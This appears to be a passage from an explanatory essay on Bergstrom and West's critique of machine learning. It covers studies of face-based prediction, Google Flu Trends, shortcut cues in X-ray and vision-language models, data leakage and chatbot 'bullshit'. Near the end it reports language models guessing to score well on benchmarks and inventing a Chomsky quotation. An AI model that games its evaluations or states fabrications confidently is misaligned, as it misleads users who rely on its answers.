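| Whole face, one photo | 0.68 | 0.77 | Leuner |
| Whole face, all of a person's photos | 0.66 | 0.70 | Dawei Wang |
| Facial landmarks, one photo | 0.62 | 0.72 | Leuner |
| 25 blocks of colour, one photo | 0.63 | 0.72 | Leuner |
| Expression, head angle, glasses and open eyes | 0.55 | 0.61 | Dawei Wang |

Dawei Wang then covered more and more of each picture, starting from the centre. The classifier still did better than chance with 96.7% of the picture hidden and only a thin border left. It also did better than chance when each picture had been blurred to a single colour, and face shape cannot explain either result.

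The brightness of the pictures also undermined one of the hormonal explanations. Yilun Wang and Kosinski had noticed that straight men's faces looked darker and suggested that testosterone might darken the skin. Dawei Wang found that the backgrounds of straight men's pictures were darker too, by about as much as the faces. Testosterone can't darken a background, so the lighting or the choice of picture is a better explanation.

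Bergstrom and West were therefore right that self-presentation contributes. It is still unclear whether it explains the whole result. The measures of expression, pose and glasses score much lower than the whole face, and the difference could come from face shape or from some aspect of presentation that nobody measured. Dawei Wang thinks dating photographs can't settle the question.

The original scores may also have been too high. *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, an anonymous reanalysis published by the statistician Andrew Gelman, reshuffled the data that Wang and Kosinski had shared, repeated their procedure for selecting photographs, and got AUCs below 0.57. Gelman had not checked this work, and Wang and Kosinski had added noise to the shared data to protect people's privacy. The two replications make it likely that the effect is real, but neither reached 0.81 for men with one photograph.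 If the selection of photographs was flawed, a reader who followed Bergstrom and West's advice to leave the technical procedure alone would not have found the problem.

### Politics and personality

Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, object to the search for a purely biological signal, because people recognise one another's orientation through social cues. In their view, removing the effects of grooming removes most of what there was to study. However, researchers have to remove those effects to find out whether face shape matters.

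Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images*, tested whether faces could be used to predict political orientation. They used standardised photographs of expressionless faces and adjusted for age, gender and ethnicity. The model's predictions correlated with people's scores on a political scale at 0.22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That accounts for about 5% of the variation between people. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the model would pick the more conservative of two people about 57% of the time. It also worked on ordinary pictures of 3,401 politicians, but the correlation was only about 0.13.

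Human judges reached 0.21 on the standardised photographs, nearly matching the program. This fits Bergstrom and West's suspicion that software outperforms people on dating photographs because it combines cues from grooming and style better, though a study of politics can't settle a question about sexual orientation. The result still counts against the view that faces reveal nothing once grooming is gone. Kosinski and colleagues found that conservatives tended to have larger lower faces. They did not show why, and several of the alternative causes Bergstrom and West suggest, such as diet, would fit this finding.

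In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025) went back to pictures that people choose for themselves, using software to infer personality from the LinkedIn photographs of 96,000 business-school graduates. The inferred traits predicted pay and seniority. They correlated only modestly with grades and test scores, but improved predictions of careers about as much as grades and test scores did. However, a polished photograph may itself be a sign of ambition or money. Employers may also favour certain faces, as the North Carolina judges seem to have done, and then a score taken from the face would predict pay even if it measured nothing about personality.

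## Misleading cues and unreliable outputs in later AI systems

Bergstrom and West discuss the sexual orientation study in the eighth chapter of *Calling Bullshit*, "Calling Bullshit on Big Data". The chapter also covers Google's attempt to track flu through web searches, a program that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background, and one that looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays. Shortform's *Bullshit*, a summary of the chapter, divides the problems into flawed training data and chance connections that a program finds when it has enough data to search.

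### Google Flu Trends

Google launched Flu Trends in 2008 to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu-like symptoms. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the official figures with a delay. Google's engineers compared 50 million common search terms with several years of CDC figures and built their model from the 45 terms that matched best.

With so many candidate search terms, some will match flu levels by luck. Suppose the engineers had known only whether flu was above or below normal in each of 20 unrelated weeks. A search term with no connection to flu has a one-in-two chance of matching in any week, so its chance of matching in all 20 is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Among 50 million such terms, about 48 would match in all 20 weeks, but they would predict week 21 no better than chance.

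The engineers had 1,152 data points, but these were weekly figures from nine regions where flu rises every winter, so they were far from independent. Searches about high school basketball also matched the flu figures well because the season falls in winter, and the engineers removed them.

Google built Flu Trends to predict the CDC's figure for the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, but in February 2013 *Nature* reported that its predictions were more than double that figure. David Lazer and colleagues (2014) found in *The Parable of Google Flu* that its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks since August 2011. A simple projection from the CDC's two-week-old figures was more accurate. They blamed chance correlations and Google's frequent changes to its search engine, which affected what people searched for.

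Bergstrom and West trace the failure to the lack of a theory about which searches should predict flu. West told Times Higher Education that machine learning makes "data-dredging", or trying variables until some match, "super easy". A lay reader could have raised this objection as soon as Google published the number of search terms.

A reader could not have predicted how large Flu Trends' error would be. The model had done well on a flu season that the engineers held back from training, but that season was another ordinary winter, which made it an easy test. The first version missed the 2009 flu pandemic, which began in spring, and Lazer and colleagues called that version "part flu detector, part winter detector".

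### Chest X-rays

A shortcut is harder to notice than a chance match because it can stay perfectly reliable as long as the data come from the same source, while a chance match disappears in new data.

John Zech, Eric Oermann and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest x-rays. *Neural network trained to interpret chest x-rays*, a report on their study, gives results for a network trained on x-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Its AUC was 0.802 on held-back x-rays from Mount Sinai, 0.717 on x-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and 0.756 on x-rays from Indiana. The confidence interval for Indiana, 0.674 to 0.838, includes the Mount Sinai figure, so only the drop at the NIH is clear.

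The team also trained a network on combined pictures from Mount Sinai and the NIH. About 34% of the Mount Sinai pictures showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH's. A program could exploit this difference by scoring every Mount Sinai picture higher than every NIH picture, without using any information about the lungs.

In the test set, Mount Sinai supplied about 91.5% of the pictures with pneumonia and 20% of those without. If one picture of each kind is chosen at random, the chance that the pneumonia picture is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH is 0.915 × 0.80, or about 73%. Such a program would rank all of those pairs correctly. In another 25% of pairs, both pictures come from the same hospital, so the program would have to guess and would get half of them right. Its AUC would therefore be about 0.86.

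The real network scored 0.931 on held-back pictures from the two hospitals but only 0.815 on those from Indiana. It could easily have used the shortcut, because another network the team trained to recognise a picture's source was right more than 99.9% of the time.

The book describes one visible cue, the word "PORTABLE" printed in a corner of images from portable X-ray machines. Hospitals use these machines for patients too ill to go to the radiology department, so the word helps predict pneumonia. But doctors learn nothing new from it, and it would be no use in a hospital with a different machine. The retinal classifier did much better in a similar test, keeping most of its accuracy at a second hospital.

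### Who noticed first

Computer scientists knew about such cues before the course and well before the book. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros took 1,000 pictures from each of twelve standard image collections and trained a classifier to identify which collection a new picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. Researchers had been using these collections as samples of the same visual world. Bowyer and colleagues' mugshot experiment relied on the same effect nine years later.

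The bibliography (*Библиография*) of Mann, Ivanov and Ferber's Russian edition does not list Torralba and Efros among the chapter's sources. Bergstrom and West mainly contributed a test that lay readers could apply by asking what else differs between the two sets of pictures. In *An Introduction to Calling Bullshit*, they call this thinking outside the black box and argue that people need it more often in everyday life than they need statistical methods.

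Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin (2016) deliberately made a bad program for telling huskies from wolves. In its training pictures, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its answers, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Only 12 students mentioned snow as a possible cue, and 10 trusted the program. They then showed the students which parts of a picture had most influenced the answer. After that, 25 mentioned snow and only 3 trusted the program.

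The researchers had found the influential parts by hiding pieces of the picture and recording how the answer changed. This method doesn't require opening the black box either, but it does require a copy of the program, which a newspaper reader will rarely have. However, nobody had told the students to ask how the pictures were collected, as Bergstrom and West would have done.

### Errors that only the code reveals

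Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University study data leakage, in which information from the test reaches a program during training. Their paper *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023) gathers reviews that found leakage affecting 294 papers across 17 fields. By 2024 their list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. The problem is widespread, but its rate is unknown because nobody has checked a random sample of papers.

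A lay reader could catch some cases of data leakage by reading the list of variables. One study used patients' prescriptions for blood-pressure drugs to predict who had high blood pressure, but doctors prescribe those drugs to people they have already diagnosed.

Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined four papers on predicting civil wars, which had reported that complex machine learning models did much better than logistic regression, a far older method. In one of them, the researchers had filled gaps in their data with estimates before separating the test cases from the training cases, so the estimates carried information about the outcomes the model was supposed to predict. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors in the four papers, the complex models had no substantial advantage.

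According to Kapoor and Narayanan, nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers. A sceptical reader might have wondered why the new models did so well, but would have needed the data and code to find out. This limits Bergstrom and West's claim that outsiders usually don't need to open the black box.

### Answering questions about missing pictures

Newer systems called vision-language models answer written questions about pictures. Researchers can test them for shortcuts by removing the picture. A model that still answers correctly must have relied on the wording of the question, general knowledge or luck.

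*SurgCheck* (2026) applied this test to questions about surgical images, such as what action is under way and which body part it targets. The researchers fine-tuned a model for the task, then gave it the original questions with and without the images. They also paired the images with rewritten questions that gave away less of the answer.

| Topic of question | Original question, with image | Original question, no image | Rewritten question, with image |
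|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 79.4 | 72.6 | 29.7 |
| Target | 52.6 | 47.8 | 36.9 |

The model kept about 91% of its score on both kinds of question when it had no image. That alone does not prove that it ignored the images, because it could have used them even when it could guess the answer from the question. The rewritten questions provide stronger evidence, because the model had the image and still lost well over half its score on actions. It can't have been getting much from the picture. Rewriting may have made the questions harder in other ways, but that is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

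Models can also answer some visual questions outside surgery without the images or video. *MMGist* (2026) reports a test in which five models from different companies were given only the text of questions from several benchmarks, the standard sets of questions researchers use to compare models. On MMMU, a set of university-level questions with pictures, they were right 51.2% of the time. Most MMMU questions are multiple choice, so guessing accounts for part of that score. In *Watch Before You Answer* (2026), language models that had never learned from images correctly answered about 39–45% of the questions in video benchmarks. Larger models did better on those benchmarks, but they also did better without the video, which suggests that they had improved more at handling language than at interpreting video.

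Better questions can remove most of the problem. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) describes a benchmark with carefully controlled wording. Models answered 40–69% of its basic questions correctly with the image and only 5–9% without it. The wording was the same both times, so the models must have used the images. Many of the older scores therefore reflect the questions more than the models' ability to interpret images. *Chimera* (2025) found that larger models relied somewhat less on clues in the wording when answering questions about diagrams.

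Developers have started to routinely test vision language models without images. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?*, published in October 2026, includes this test for three recent models. Some of the scores that stayed high without images came from models that repeatedly gave the same answer, which happened to be a common correct answer.

### From false discoveries to fluent text

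In 2025 Bergstrom and West released *Modern-Day Oracles or Bullshit Machines?*, a free online course of 18 short lessons on large language models. They accept that these systems can save people a lot of time and are a dramatic step towards making computers accessible to everyone. But they also expect the systems to "saturate our information environment with bullshit" on a scale nobody has seen before.

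Bergstrom and West's complaint about chatbots differs from their complaint about Wu and Zhang. The criminal-face program only sorted photographs, and the two researchers drew the false conclusion themselves, whereas a chatbot also writes the conclusion. In *Teaching with Modern-Day Oracles or Bullshit Machines?*, the instructors' guide to the course, Bergstrom and West compare a language model to a phone's autocomplete, which suggests the next word. If a model only continues a text in a likely way, the same process produces its true and false sentences.

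Bergstrom and West prefer Frankfurt's word "bullshit" to "hallucination", the usual term for a model's inventions, because they think "hallucination" treats the machine as a person and excuses its mistakes. When they asked ChatGPT's 4o model for left-wing criticism of Western civilisation, it produced a fake quotation from Noam Chomsky.

Frankfurt used "bullshit" to describe what people say when they don't care whether it is true. A program doesn't care about anything, so the word has to refer to the way it produces text, which developers can change. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) argues that the usual tests encourage guessing because they penalize a wrong answer no more than "I don't know". If a right answer instead earned one point, a wrong answer lost three, and declining to answer scored zero, a model with probability *p* of being right could expect *p* − 3(1 − *p*)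 points from guessing, which is positive only if *p* is above 75%.

OpenAI compared two of its small models on a set of difficult factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model answered no more questions correctly, but it made about a third as many errors because it often declined to answer. "Disregard for truth" fairly describes a system that answers 99% of questions and gets three-quarters of them wrong. The phrase fits the newer model less well, although a 26% error rate is still high for anyone who relies on its answers without checking them.

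Errors have become rare on some kinds of problem. Chandra and colleagues' *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, and it reached the right final answer in 49. Several of its answers had looked wrong at first because the human solutions contained mistakes. A reader could not have predicted this result from the autocomplete comparison, which describes how a model produces text but not how often that text will be true.

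Bergstrom and West's course includes examples of AI models succeeding. They played GeoGuessr, a game in which players work out where a street photograph was taken, against ChatGPT's o3 model. For a street in Athens, their guess was within five miles of the correct location and the model's was within two. They report that it beats them almost every time. They also sort tasks by whether sincerity matters, and would let a model write an appeal against a parking ticket but never a fan letter. They expect some of what they wrote in early 2025 to prove wrong within a year or two, and they keep a public log of corrections.

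### Outputs that anyone can check

Readers could ask where Wu and Zhang's 1,856 photographs came from. They can't trace a large language model's training text in the same way, because there is far more of it than anyone could read and companies rarely publish it. Readers therefore have to judge the model by its outputs, some of which are much easier to check than others.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day Lean's community certified it as correct (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*,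 November 2026).

People can accept the result without reading 17 million lines or knowing anything about Claude's training data. Lean checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones, regardless of whether a mathematician, a language model or chance suggested it. People still have to confirm that the statement Lean checked is the Riemann hypothesis, but that statement is far shorter than its proof.

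Most AI output comes without such a check, even in mathematics. OpenAI posted 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts in October 2026, and about 45% of them included proof code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). The company withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026).

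A reader can check the Chomsky quotation too, by searching Chomsky's work, but this takes much longer than ChatGPT needed to write it. The reader also has to suspect first that something is wrong, and Bergstrom and West warn that people find ChatGPT more credible the less they know about the subject.
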